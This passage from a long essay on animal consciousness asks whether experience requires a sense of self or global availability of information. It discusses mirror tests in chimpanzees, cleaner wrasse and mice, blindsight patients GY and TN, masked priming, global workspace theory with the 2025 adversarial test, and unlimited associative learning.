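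This second argument makes the existence of an experience depend too much on the ability to judge it. Someone delirious with fever may be unable to reflect on her own mind for an hour, but it is hard to believe there is no fact about whether her head hurt. Carruthers accepts similar conclusions about infants and some adults with brain damage. When a reader of the blog objected that we tend to regard such adults as conscious, Carruthers replied that what we tend to think is irrelevant. His position is consistent, but accepting it means trusting a disputed theory over some of our firmest beliefs about pain.

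In *Global workspace theory and animal consciousness*, Birch criticises the first argument. He points out that Carruthers expects science to overturn one part of our ordinary concept of experience, that there is always a fact about whether a creature has it, but holds that science could never overturn another part, that experience does not come in degrees. Birch also thinks that experience might depend on a core broadcasting mechanism that some animals definitely have, however else their brains differ from ours. In *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy*, Black objects that Carruthers's reasoning would imply that there are no facts about human consciousness either.

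Neither of Carruthers's positions supports the view that dogs have experiences and flies don't. In 1989 he denied experience to both, and in 2019 he held that the question has no answer for either. Anyone who wants to use introspection to separate dogs from flies would have to find a form of self-representation that dogs have and flies lack, and then explain why a burn could not hurt without it.

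## Is a concept of self required?

Chalmers says only that simple systems *perhaps* lack a concept of self, and much depends on which of the abilities called self-consciousness is meant, since some don't require a concept. By Evans's standard, a creature with a concept of itself could use it in many different thoughts, for instance that it is hungry, that it is smaller than its rival or that it made a mess. Flies almost certainly can't think such thoughts, and it is unclear how many of them a dog can think. But people who believe that experience requires a self often mean something simpler, which a fly might well have.

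### One's own movements

When someone looks from one side of a room to the other, the image of the room slides across her retinas, but the room seems to stay still. If she closes one eye and gently presses on the other through the lid, the image also slides, but now the room seems to move. When she looks across the room, her brain sends a command to the eye muscles and keeps a copy of it, called an efference copy. The brain uses this copy to predict how the image will shift and cancels the predicted shift. When her finger moves the eye, there is no command to copy, so nothing cancels the shift.

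Chittka and colleagues give the example of a fist that suddenly appears in front of someone. If he has just raised his own hand to look at his knuckles, there is no cause for alarm, but otherwise somebody may be about to hit him. The two fists may look alike, but only his own comes with an efference copy.

Insects have the same problem whenever they turn. In 1950 Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt, who introduced the term, fixed a hoverfly's head upside down. When the fly moved where it could see its surroundings, it kept going in circles. With its head reversed, the actual shift was opposite to the predicted one, so the two added up instead of cancelling, and each small turn set off another.

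The neuroscientist Björn Merker argued in 2005 that the problem of separating one's own movements from outside events may help to explain why experience evolved. People see a steady world and are unaware of the calculations that keep it steady. Merker suggested that experience gives a moving animal a stable scene on which to base its decisions. One could conclude that a creature unable to make this separation would have no such scene, and therefore no experience.

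The case of R.W., a man with brain damage, is some evidence against that conclusion. Thomas Haarmeier and colleagues reported in 1997 that R.W. could not compensate for his own eye movements when he followed a moving object, so the stationary background seemed to move and he felt dizzy. His experience became unstable but did not stop. But R.W. had lost only part of the ability, and he might have had no experience if he had never had any of it. A better reason to doubt the conclusion is that Merker's account concerns a stable *scene*, and it is hard to see why a creature would need one to feel warm or sick.

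### One's own body

Moving animals also have to take account of their size. Bumblebees of the same species vary greatly in size, and Sridhar Ravi and colleagues studied how they fly through gaps in a wall. According to Chittka and colleagues, larger bees avoided small gaps that smaller bees accepted. Bees inspected a gap from different angles before going through, and if it was barely wide enough, they turned their bodies to avoid hitting the edges.

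Bees of different sizes responded differently to the same gap, so they can't have been responding to its width alone. Something in each bee's brain must vary with the size of her body. She may have learned from repeatedly bumping into stems how wide an opening has to look before she can fly straight through it, which would not require an idea of herself.

Some ants may need to know which legs are theirs. When experimenters tied down a *Cataglyphis* ant with nylon thread and partly buried it, its nestmates dug it out. They bit hard at the thread but pulled only gently on the trapped ant's legs. Several ants often joined in, so each had to distinguish its own legs from those of the others. Mice show a related ability. People who see a rubber hand stroked in time with their own hidden hand often start to feel that the rubber hand is theirs, and *Embodiment of an artificial limb in mice* reports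 that mice behave similarly in settings like this.

The psychologist James Gibson argued that perceiving the world always involves perceiving oneself. Seeing that a cup is within reach, for example, involves seeing something about the length of one's arm. But a person can feel a touch without feeling that the part touched is hers. In 2002 Gabriella Bottini and colleagues described F.B., a woman who believed after a stroke that her left hand belonged to her niece. Blindfolded, she reported feeling nothing when the examiner said he was about to touch her left hand, but she reported the touch when he said he was about to touch her niece's hand. F.B. still felt that most of her body was her own, so the case doesn't show that someone could have experiences without any awareness of a body.

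It is therefore uncertain whether experience requires a creature to track its own movements and body. The two could occur together without either depending on the other, because almost any animal that moves has a use for such tracking whether or not it feels anything. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025), in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, suggest that this simple kind of self-awareness may go back to the evolution of central nervous systems. If so, worms, insects and molluscs have it too. If experience does require it, flies meet the requirement, so it is no reason to accept experience in dogs and deny it in flies. Some researchers make the much stronger claim that an insect's model of its own moving body is *enough* for experience.

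### The mirror test

Awareness of one's own mental states is more demanding, and higher-order theorists argue that experience requires it. Another ability is awareness of how one appears to others. The sociologist Charles Cooley and the philosopher George Herbert Mead thought that people acquire a self by learning to see themselves from other people's point of view. If experience required a self of this kind, a creature that could not see itself as others do would have no experiences.

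The best-known test of whether an animal can take such a view uses a mirror. The psychologist Gordon Gallup first carried it out in 1970, and Gallup, in *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977), describes what he did:

1. He left each chimpanzee alone with a full-length mirror for ten days. At first the chimpanzees bobbed, called and made threats, as they would at a stranger. After two or three days they began to use the mirror to pick food from their teeth and groom parts of themselves that they could not otherwise see.
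2. He anaesthetised each chimpanzee and painted a red dye on one eyebrow ridge and the top of the opposite ear. He had tried the dye on himself to make sure that he could neither feel nor smell it.
3. When the chimpanzees had recovered, he counted how often they touched the marks without a mirror.
4. He brought back the mirror and counted again.

The chimpanzees touched the marks more than 25 times as often with the mirror as without it. Some then looked at or sniffed their fingers. Chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror before Gallup marked them ignored the dye and treated the reflection as another animal. Three species of monkey failed the test. Gallup later gave one macaque more than 2,400 hours with a mirror, and it still showed no convincing sign of recognising itself, although monkeys can use mirrors to find food.

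Cecilia Heyes objected that the chimpanzees might still have been drowsy when Gallup counted their touches without the mirror. As the anaesthetic wore off, they would touch their faces more and sometimes hit a mark by chance. Gallup, Anderson and Shillito reply in *The Mirror Test* that most researchers wait until the animals have fully recovered, sometimes for over 24 hours. Chimpanzees also touch the marks most when the mirror first appears and then lose interest, whereas touching would increase gradually if they were recovering from a drug. In a later experiment, they touched the marked eyebrow and ear far more than the unmarked ones. These replies are convincing, and chimpanzees very probably connect the reflection with their own bodies.

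Gallup suggested that monkeys may have experiences without being aware of having them. He and his colleagues also found that wild-born chimpanzees touched the marks 13.5 times as often as chimpanzees raised in isolation. Of three other isolated chimpanzees, two showed the first signs of self-recognition after three months in a shared cage, but the third, which stayed alone, did not. This fits Cooley and Mead's theory, though Gallup admitted that isolation may instead have damaged the animals' ability to learn. On either explanation, it would be absurd to conclude that a chimpanzee raised alone can't feel pain until it has lived with another.

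### Failing and passing

Dogs and cats fail the standard mirror test, so anyone who accepts that they have experience can't treat passing it as a requirement for experience. Babies fail it too. According to Gallup and his co-authors, some children use their reflection to find a mark on their nose at around 18 months, and most do so by the age of two. Some people with Alzheimer's disease can no longer recognise themselves. One man with damage to his right prefrontal cortex could identify other people in a mirror but insisted that his reflection was somebody else. These failures give us no reason to doubt that these people see the mirror, or that a one-year-old feels a bump on the head.

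An animal can also fail the mirror test despite having a sense of self. It may not care about the mark, or may have no way to touch it. Gorillas avoid looking each other in the face, which may be why they usually fail. Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022) report in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* that even among 97 chimpanzees only about 40 per cent passed, and it would be odd to conclude that the rest had no sense of self. In 2017 Alexandra Horowitz found that dogs, which rely heavily on smell, sniffed a mixture of their own odour and another smell for longer than they sniffed either one alone. They may have recognised the odour as their own, or merely noticed a change in something familiar.

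Passing the mirror test is also hard to interpret, as in the case of the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish. Masanori Kohda and colleagues injected a brown, parasite-like mark under the skin of the throat, where a wrasse could see it only in a mirror. In the 2022 experiments, all 14 fish scraped their throats when there was a mirror, and none did so without one. Green and blue marks had no effect.

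The primatologist de Waal (2019), in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, objected to the group's first results partly because the marks might irritate the skin. Later experiments make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Fish with a more deeply injected mark scraped themselves with or without a mirror, as one would expect if it itched, but fish with the normal mark scraped only in front of a mirror. Seeing a marked fish through glass did not make them scrape. However, five of nine fish that had never seen a mirror before also scraped within two hours. Perhaps they recognized themselves very quickly, or perhaps scraping doesn't require self-recognition. *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish* argues that fast recognition would count against an explanation by associative learning, but that assumes the scraping shows recognition.

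Kohda and his co-authors rely more on photographs. Wrasse that had learned about mirrors attacked photographs of strangers but not of themselves, and when the researchers combined heads and bodies from different fish, the wrasse attacked only the pictures with a stranger's face. They also scraped their throats after seeing a brown mark on their own photograph, but not on a stranger's. Since a photograph doesn't move when the fish moves, the wrasse can't have been matching movements. The researchers infer that the fish have a mental image of their own face, and therefore "private self-awareness", a term that the psychologist Alain Morin uses for awareness of one's own emotions, sensations and goals. The photographs are fairly good evidence of the mental image. But others can see a fish's face too, and a fish could remember what its face looks like without being aware of any of its mental states.

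Mice pass the mirror test only with a good deal of help. In *Mice pass the mirror test, a classic indicator of self-recognition* (2023), Jun Yokose and colleagues put ink on the foreheads of black mice. In front of a mirror, the mice groomed their heads more if the ink was white and covered at least 0.6 square centimetres, but not if it was black or covered only 0.2 square centimetres. They also had to be used to mirrors and to have grown up with other black mice. Yokose thinks the feel of the ink helped them connect the mark with the reflection. When the researchers silenced certain cells in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, the extra grooming stopped. Some of the same cells became active when a mouse saw another mouse of its strain, so they may store the appearance of a familiar kind of mouse and not only the mouse's own. The researchers say that noticing a change in its appearance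 doesn't necessarily make a mouse "self-aware".

The results for insects are weaker. *Myrmica* ants reportedly passed a version of the test, but Chittka and colleagues point out that it lacked appropriate controls. *Polistes* paper wasps looked more promising because some species recognise one another by their faces. Riojas-Schnier and Toth, in *Insights into insect cognition through mirror-induced behaviour in paper wasps* (2022), put visible marks on the faces of nest-founding queens. The queens touched the mirror more, and groomed themselves less, than when the marks were invisible. They may have taken the reflection for an unfamiliar wasp.

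If a wasp passed the mirror test, we would learn that it can connect a reflection with its own body. But recognising one's own face seems no more related to feeling pain than recognising someone else's.

### A life story

The most demanding kind of self is the character in a person's life story. Dennett calls the self a "centre of narrative gravity", which people create by telling stories about themselves. One could argue that an experience has nobody to belong to until such a story exists.

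After a motorcycle accident in 1981, a Canadian man known as K.C. could not remember any event from his life or imagine his own future. The psychologist Endel Tulving, who studied him, thought K.C. could no longer relive his past but was still conscious of the present. K.C. still knew some facts about himself, so he had not completely lost his life story. But it is hard to believe that losing those facts too would have stopped him from tasting his coffee. Babies do not have a life story yet, and dogs probably never do.

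### Losing the sense of self

Some people who have taken psychedelic drugs such as LSD or psilocybin report that for a while they had no sense of self of any kind, and some experienced meditators report much the same. If they are right, a person can have experiences without any sense of self. We don't have to guess whether these people had experiences, since they are describing their own.

It is less clear what they lost. In a questionnaire that Matthew Nour and colleagues published in 2016, people rate statements such as "I lost all sense of ego", but also whether they felt less absorbed in their own concerns. Someone who forgets her worries for an hour has not lost her self in any surprising sense. Other people report losing track of where their body ends, or of who they are. These reports suggest that experience can continue without a sense of one's body or life story, but they seldom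 show that every kind of self disappeared at once.

The reports also depend on memory and later description. A person who says "there was no me" remembers the episode as something that happened to her, which is puzzling if she had no sense of herself at the time. She may have had a faint one and forgotten it. Or she may remember only colours and sounds, and infer later that they were hers because she could only remember her own experiences. Large doses can also impair memory, so people may describe the most extreme episodes least accurately. And anyone who has read that psychedelics dissolve the ego may use that description when they struggle to find ordinary words for what happened.

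The Danish philosopher Dan Zahavi thinks that one kind of self remains as long as there is any experience. When two people taste the same coffee, each is aware of their own tasting in a way that the other is not. Zahavi calls this feature "for-me-ness" and regards it as a minimal self. A person doesn't notice it as something separate from the taste of the coffee, and she doesn't need to think about herself to have it. It also differs from Rosenthal's higher-order thoughts, because it is a feature of the experience and not a second state that represents it. A minimal self is therefore not a concept of self, and a baby could have a minimal self long before it could think "this pain is mine".

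Zahavi's claim can mean two things. If it means only that every experience belongs to somebody, few people will disagree, and no drug could provide a counterexample. F.B. thought the hand was her niece's, but she was still the one who felt the touch. If it means that every experience *feels* like one's own, the drug and meditation reports count against it, though not decisively, since people may overlook a feeling that is always there.

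Neither version helps us decide whether flies have experience. If every experience includes a minimal self, we can't find out whether a fly has a minimal self without first finding out whether it feels anything.

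## Is it enough to discriminate information and act on it?

In his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers suggests that what is most essential to experience is discriminating between inputs, acting on the difference, and making the information available to the system as a whole. A fly may do all this and still lack all four of the capacities he set aside.

The first two parts are easy to meet. A lamp that switches on at dusk meets them, and so does the human gut, which detects what someone has eaten and releases different hormones in response, though the person feels none of this. If the condition is to separate what we experience from what we don't, it has to do so mainly through the third part.

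In 1995, Chalmers made the third part more precise by proposing that experience goes with the direct availability of information for global control. "Global" means that the information can guide many kinds of behaviour, including speech in creatures that talk. "Direct" excludes roundabout routes. A woman with diabetes who reads on a meter that her blood sugar is high can tell her doctor and change her lunch, but she doesn't feel her blood sugar. The information reached the rest of her mind only through her eyes, and she experiences a number on a screen.

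The meaning of "global" is less clear for a small creature. Information could be global because it reaches most of the system or because it reaches many different processes. An animal that could only feed and flee might make everything it detects available to both activities. It would fully meet the first standard but barely meet the second. Chalmers's reasoning extends to very simple systems only if something like the first standard is right. But the human evidence supports the second equally well, because information that reaches most of a human brain also reaches many processes.

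### A spinal cord that learns

The headless cockroaches and the rats with severed spinal cords that Chittka and colleagues mention show how much a nervous system can do without the third part. In 1962 Adrian Horridge hung headless cockroaches over a dish of salt water. One cockroach received a shock whenever its leg dipped into the water. A second received shocks at the same moments, wherever its own leg was. After about half an hour, the first had learned to hold its leg up. When Horridge then shocked both cockroaches only when they lowered the leg, the first received fewer shocks.

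James Grau and colleagues ran a similar experiment on rats in 1998. They cut the spinal cord high in the back, so that no signals could pass between the brain and the hind legs, and shocked one hind leg whenever it hung down. The rats gradually kept the leg bent for longer. Other rats received the same shocks regardless of what their legs did. These rats didn't learn to bend the leg, and they later showed the spinal version of learned helplessness, failing to learn even when bending would have prevented the shocks.

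A rat's spinal cord, when cut off from the brain, can still distinguish a raised leg from a lowered one and change what the leg does according to the consequences, so it does more than produce fixed reflexes. If discriminating and acting were enough for experience, the isolated cord would have experiences of its own, separate from those of the rat's brain.

Some people have accepted that discriminating information and acting on it is enough for experience. In 1853 the physiologist Eduard Pflüger saw that a headless frog will wipe acid off its skin with one foot, and may use the other if that foot is cut off. He concluded that the spinal cord is conscious. It is hard to prove him wrong. People whose spinal cords have been completely severed may still pull a foot away from a pinprick while reporting that they feel nothing. But their reports come from the brain, which gets no signals from the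 cord below the cut, so they couldn't report any pain there.

Still, there is little reason to accept Pflüger's view. If we do, we should also wonder whether each of us has a second subject of experience in the lower back, and the only evidence of one is the movements themselves. It is more reasonable to think that the spinal cord probably discriminates, acts and even learns without experiencing anything.

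### Blindsight

Blindsight is a harder case, because people with it can point to, guess at and answer questions about things they say they cannot see. Phillips describes the two best-known patients in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*. When GY was eight, a traffic accident led to bleeding in his brain that destroyed nearly all of his left primary visual cortex. He could not see to his right, and as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. DB had damage to his right primary visual cortex and reported seeing nothing in the left half of his visual field.

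When experimenters asked DB and GY to guess, both did far better than chance. DB could tell an X from an O and say how a line was tilted. GY could tell emotional facial expressions apart, and in some conditions he could say which way something was moving with almost 100 per cent accuracy. *Unconscious knowledge* distinguishes patients with type I, who are unaware of the stimulus altogether, from patients with type II, who are aware of something that doesn't seem visual to them. GY sometimes had type II, especially when something moved quickly.

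A third patient, TN, lost the visual cortex on both sides of his brain in two strokes. In a test described in *Looming sensitive cortical regions without V1 input*, he could not report any of the small white circles shown at 64 positions in front of him. Yet *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex* (2008) reports that he walked down a long corridor and steered around the barriers in it. In everyday life he still uses a stick and needs a guide, according to *Neural correlates of body and face perception following bilateral destruction*. Whatever he detected in the corridor guided his walking, but he could not use it to decide that he no longer needed the stick.

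On the usual interpretation, these patients discriminate visual information and act on it without experiencing what they discriminate. They meet the first two parts of Chalmers's condition but not the third. GY could use information about what was on his right to choose between two answers an experimenter offered him, but he didn't use it to plan his day. Once an experimenter told him that his guess was correct, he could reason about the information, but by then it had reached him indirectly, like the diabetic's information about blood sugar.

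An experiment by Navindra Persaud and Alan Cowey shows how limited this access can be. They asked GY to say where a striped patch had *not* appeared. On his sighted side he did this better as the patch became easier to see, but on his blind side he got worse. When the stripes had high contrast, he wrongly chose the patch's real position 62 per cent of the time, about as often as when the task was to choose it (64 per cent). The information biased his choice towards the patch, but he could not use it to choose the other place.

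### Faint experience or none?

Phillips thinks that people with blindsight have visual experiences in their blind field, but don't call them seeing because the experiences are so faint and strange. If he is right, blindsight is not a case of discrimination without experience.

His argument uses signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty. The theory assumes that the evidence for a stimulus varies from trial to trial, but is stronger on average when there is a stimulus than when there is none. A person's sensitivity, d′, is the distance between these two averages, measured in standard deviations. Their criterion is how strong the evidence has to be before they say "yes, I saw something". Two people with the same sensitivity can have very different criteria, as when a nervous guard reports every rustle and a relaxed one reports only footsteps.

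A strict criterion can make good vision look like blindness. If GY's sensitivity were 2 and he said "yes" only when the evidence lay at least 2 standard deviations above the midpoint between the two averages, he would report only about 16 per cent of the stimuli. If he instead had to say which of two intervals contained the stimulus, he would need no criterion, because he could choose the interval with the stronger evidence. He would be right about 92 per cent of the time. The sensitivity in this example is invented, but Paul Azzopardi and Cowey found that GY's criterion was about 2 when he had to say yes or no and close to 0 when he had to choose between intervals.

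Phillips explains GY's failure with the striped patch in the same way. GY may have followed the rule of choosing the place with the stronger signal unless he clearly saw the patch, in which case he would choose the other place. Since he seldom counted anything on his blind side as clearly seen, he would keep choosing the wrong place even if he faintly experienced the patch.

Some reports support Phillips. When Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth let GY say he was "aware" of something, instead of asking whether he had "seen" it, he responded to stimuli almost everywhere in his blind field. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) first replicated the usual findings in another patient, GR. They then used a scale that allowed answers between seeing and not seeing, and concluded that GR had degraded conscious vision.

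Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that some patients experience some stimuli, but argue that a vague impression that something has happened can't explain how a patient knows whether a line was horizontal or vertical, unless the impression also includes the line's direction. In one study that Phillips cites, a patient reported awareness on more than half of the trials while performing at chance in four out of five tasks.

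Michel and Lau rely most on a comparison between GY's sighted and blind sides. Persaud and colleagues made the stimuli on his sighted side weaker until he could discriminate equally well on both sides. He still reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials on the sighted side and only 3 per cent on the blind side. He was just as willing to bet money on his blind-side answers, so he was not generally timid about them. But his high bets there were a poorer guide to which answers were right, so he seemed to know that he was doing well without being able to tell on which trials.

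Phillips replies that equal performance doesn't show equal vision. A colour-blind driver can tell that a traffic light means stop from its position, while a driver who can't recognise shapes can tell from its colour. They do equally well but rely on very different experiences. GY might likewise base his answers on something so unlike ordinary sight that he is reluctant to call it awareness.

This reply is fair, but Phillips has to use it often. Small changes in contrast, speed or position within the blind field changed how often patients reported awareness, without a matching change in their performance. The patients' criterion may have shifted each time, but people don't usually adjust their criteria so readily. GY also had decades to learn to use any odd experiences on his blind side, as blind people learn to use devices that turn camera images into touch, yet he apparently never learned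 to monitor them from trial to trial.

The two sides also disagree about GY's results with static stimuli. According to the theory, sensitivity should be √2 times higher when choosing between two intervals than when saying yes or no, because there are two pieces of evidence to compare. GY's results fit this rule for moving stimuli, which favours Phillips's view. For static ones, he did worse at saying yes or no than the rule predicts. Phillips suggests that GY's criterion varied between trials, which would make him seem less sensitive than he was. Michel and Lau reply that this variation is to be expected if he had no experience to help him keep his criterion steady. In *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, Yoshida and Isa report a similar gap in monkeys with damage to the primary visual cortex, so it is probably not peculiar to GY.

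Phillips is persuasive about fast-moving stimuli, since GY sometimes admitted that he was aware of them. For faint, static ones, Michel and Lau have the better case, though they don't prove it. The dispute is also about who has the burden of proof. *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis* (Phillips, 2021) argues that we should assume perception is conscious until the evidence shows otherwise. Michel's *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* argues that many of the usual procedures count people as conscious of a stimulus too readily.

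| | In different states for different inputs | Affects behaviour | Available to the whole system | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sight | Yes, in fine detail | Yes | Yes, directly | Yes |
| Blindsight | Yes, but less finely | Yes, mostly when someone asks for a guess | Barely, and mostly by roundabout routes | Disputed |
| Isolated spinal cord | Yes, for leg position and shock | Yes, in the legs | No | Probably not |

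If Michel and Lau are right, blindsight shows that discriminating information and acting on it, even deliberately, are not enough for experience. Even if Phillips is right that blindsight doesn't show this, the spinal cord still shows that discriminating and acting are not enough. Neither view counts against the third part of the condition, because nobody has found a patient who has no experience of something but can use it as freely as a sighted person would.

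### What an eye without a cortex can do

Blindsight has made some people suspect that simpler animals see without experiencing anything. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey describes a monkey called Helen. In the 1960s Lawrence Weiskrantz removed her primary visual cortex, and a year later she seemed completely blind. But an older pathway still ran from her eyes to the midbrain, and Humphrey wondered why Helen couldn't see with it if a frog can. He sat and played with her, and within hours she was taking pieces of apple from his hand. Seven years later she ran around an arena full of obstacles, picking peanuts off the floor.

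Even if Helen had no visual experience, that would be only weak evidence that frogs have none, though they see with the same part of the brain. In a monkey, most control of behaviour depends on the cortex, so information that reaches only the midbrain has few uses, whereas a frog relies on its midbrain for nearly everything it does with its eyes. The same pathway could therefore make information widely available in one brain but not in another, and Chalmers's condition concerns what information is available for, not where it is. A fly's vision may be like GY's or like ours in this respect, and we can only find out by studying what else the fly can do with what it sees.

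### Masked primes and monkeys

Healthy people can also respond to things they say they didn't see. In a typical masked priming experiment, the experimenter flashes a small arrow, followed by a larger one that hides it. The participant presses a key to show which way the larger arrow points. People press the key faster when the two arrows point the same way, even when they can't say which way the first one pointed.

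Phillips's objection applies here too, because a faint experience of the first arrow might explain the effect. *Measuring unconscious cognition* explains that one can answer it by finding a change in timing that makes the first arrow harder to identify but increases its effect on people's speed. Dirk Vorberg and colleagues reported this pattern in 2003. If one source of information drove both measures, more of it could not improve one while worsening the other. The effect on speed must therefore have a separate source, and it can't simply reflect a weak version of the experience that people use to identify the arrow.

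*Invisible Stimuli, Implicit Thresholds* describes a related experiment with stimuli that everyone could see. Two patches, one light and one dark, appeared just before the targets and stayed on the screen. The researchers used an illusion to change how light each patch looked. People's response times depended on each patch's actual contrast with what lay next to it, not on how light it looked, so a patch could look lighter than its neighbour and still prepare people to respond faster to a darker target.

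These effects are small and brief. They show that some information affects movement without being experienced, but people don't rely on masked primes to do things like pick tomatoes or find their way home. The effects don't show whether an animal could live its whole life on such processing.

Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling perceptual awareness from nonconscious processing in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, looked for a way to tell the two kinds of processing apart in animals. They needed a task in which people do opposite things depending on whether they consciously see a cue. In a summary of the work, *Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals*, they describe it like this:

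1. Two treasure chests appeared on a screen, and one held a reward.
2. A star flashed at one of the chests. The reward was always in the *other* one.
3. On some trials the star was easy to see. On others it lasted only 17 or 33 thousandths of a second before a mask covered it.

The 36 human volunteers quickly learned to choose the chest opposite a visible star. When the star was masked and they reported seeing nothing, they chose wrongly more often than chance, because the star still drew them towards the chest it marked. Rhesus monkeys also learned the rule with visible stars, but with masked ones they were right only 43.5 per cent of the time and didn't improve over hundreds of trials.

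The sceptical review *Neuroscience of animal consciousness* describes another version, in which monkeys had to look at a target that appeared on the side opposite a cue. They reached the target faster with a 400-millisecond cue than without one, but a 17-millisecond cue slowed them down because their attention went to the cue first.

The monkeys clearly process brief and long cues in two different ways, as people do, but this doesn't establish that the second way is conscious in monkeys. We know that it is in people because they tell us so. In a monkey, a quick reflex might pull attention towards any flash, while a slower process applies a learned rule when the signal is strong enough, without either process feeling like anything. The experiment doesn't exclude this possibility or Phillips's alternative, that the masked star produces an experience too faint for the monkey to apply the rule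 to it.

Even so, the result is better evidence than most clever behaviour, because we can say which human states go with each pattern. Someone who thinks that monkeys process both kinds of cue unconsciously has to explain why their behaviour changes from one pattern to the other at the point where humans begin to experience the cue, or treat the match as a coincidence.

### Global workspace theory

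If discriminating and acting are not enough, global workspace theory is one attempt to say more exactly what is. It is the most direct development of the third part of Chalmers's condition. Bernard Baars proposed the theory in 1988, and Carruthers adopted it when he gave up higher-order theories. On Baars's account, the brain contains many specialised processors that work unconsciously and can share information through a central workspace. Chalmers compares the workspace to a communal blackboard that all the processors can read. The blackboard holds only a little at once, so the processors compete for space on it.

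Stanislas Dehaene and others have turned this into a theory about neurons. They think that when information wins the competition, activity suddenly amplifies and spreads through a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, a process they call ignition. Chalmers requires information to be *available* to the whole system. The workspace theory's condition is stronger, because the system has to broadcast the information and a bottleneck has to limit how much it can broadcast.

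A small brain could meet the condition in this general form. It would need several specialised processes (such as smell, vision and hunger), a place where they compete, and connections that carry the winner's output back to the others. The general form doesn't specify a cortex or a minimum number of neurons. But if the theory requires the particular network found in humans, no insect could meet it.

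### The 2025 test

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in *Nature*, reports a large experiment that compared the predictions of two theories. One was the version of workspace theory that gives the prefrontal cortex a central role. The other was integrated information theory, which holds that experience depends on how strongly a physical system influences itself as a whole, so even some very simple devices might have a little. Proponents of both theories helped design the test and agreed beforehand what would count as a failure, but neutral teams collected and analysed the data. The results counted against some higher-order theories.

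The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, shown from the front or the side, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They watched for certain targets, and the researchers mainly studied the brain's response to everything else. Of the participants, 120 lay in an MRI scanner, 102 sat under a device that measures the brain's magnetic fields, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

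The researchers used images that were all easy to see, and tested whether activity in a brain area matches what a person experiences for as long as they experience it. Most earlier studies had instead compared seeing with not seeing. According to the workspace theory, the prefrontal cortex should carry the content of the experience and ignite twice, when the image appears and when it disappears. According to integrated information theory, areas at the back of the cortex should carry the content the whole time and stay in synchrony with one another.

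Both theories were partly right. The researchers could tell from the electrodes whether a person was looking at a face or an object, with over 95 per cent accuracy at the back of the brain and about 70 per cent in the prefrontal cortex. But they could not tell from the prefrontal electrodes which way a face was turned, although the participants could plainly see this. In the main analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted double ignition. At the back of the brain, activity at 25 of 657 electrodes tracked how long the image lasted, as integrated information theory predicts, but the lasting synchrony it also predicts did not appear.

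According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, neither theory's central prediction survived intact. The results count less against the theories' general ideas than against their claims about where in the brain to look. A workspace theorist can still hold that experience requires a workspace without tying it to the prefrontal cortex, and the researchers point out that they couldn't directly test the mathematical or computational core of either theory. This slightly weakens the case against insects, because one reason for requiring a prefrontal cortex has lost some support, but it gives no positive reason to think that insects have a workspace. In February 2026, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues published plans to test the same two theories in other primates and in mice, in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

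### First-order theories

Dretske and Tye hold that experiences are a kind of representation of the world, and that a creature can have experiences without representing its own mind. They therefore need to say which representations are experiences, since the spinal cord also represents the leg's position in some sense.

In Tye's theory, a representation is an experience only if it is "poised", or ready to affect the creature's beliefs and desires directly. It must also be nonconceptual, as when we see shades of red on a paint card that we have no concepts for. GY's information about his blind side is not poised, because he forms no belief about what is there until he hears himself guess. The cord's information isn't poised either, because the cord has no beliefs or desires. An animal with a small brain could meet Tye's condition if it has simple beliefs and desires, and Tye has argued that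 honeybees do. If Davidson is right that belief requires language, neither bees nor dogs meet it.

Dretske relies more on learning. He thinks that evolution gave the senses the function of carrying information about the world, and that their states are experiences when a creature can learn to use this information in new ways that serve its needs and desires. A fly that learns to avoid an odour that came with a shock seems to qualify. Grau's spinal rats also come close to qualifying, which is a problem for his view. Signals about leg position have an evolved function, and the cord learned a new response to them that reduced the number of shocks. Dretske could answer that the desires have to belong to a whole animal, and that the cord has none. But then his condition would depend on desires rather than learning, which would make it much more like Tye's.

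### Unlimited associative learning

The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka agree with Forel that simple learning is not enough. They propose a more demanding kind, which they call unlimited associative learning. It has these components:

- The animal can learn about a new combination of features as a combination, for example that a red triangle means food although red things and triangles on their own do not. It can also learn new combinations of movements.
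- It can connect two events although there is a gap between them, such as a sound that ends a second before a shock.
- It can build on what it has learned. If a light predicts a sound that predicts food, the light becomes attractive too.
- It can quickly change the value that it gives to something when circumstances change.

The learning is called "unlimited" because an animal with these abilities can learn more associations than it could encounter in its lifetime, a far wider range than the spinal cord can learn.

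Ginsburg and Jablonka treat such learning as a marker of experience, not as experience itself. They began with features that many researchers associate with experience, including global availability, selective attention, the binding of features into one object, and a distinction between self and world. They argue that an animal needs all of these to learn in this way, so the learning indicates that the whole set has evolved. An animal that fails the test might still feel something, just as a newborn baby might before it can learn very much.

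Some human evidence also links learning across a time gap to conscious knowledge. In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire played people a tone that came before a puff of air to the eye. When the tone was still sounding as the puff arrived, people learned to blink at the tone whether or not they had noticed the connection. When a gap of half a second or more separated the two, only people who had noticed the connection learned. Other psychologists have disputed how general this result is, and noticing that the tone predicts the puff is more than experiencing the tone. The result also supports the link only in people.

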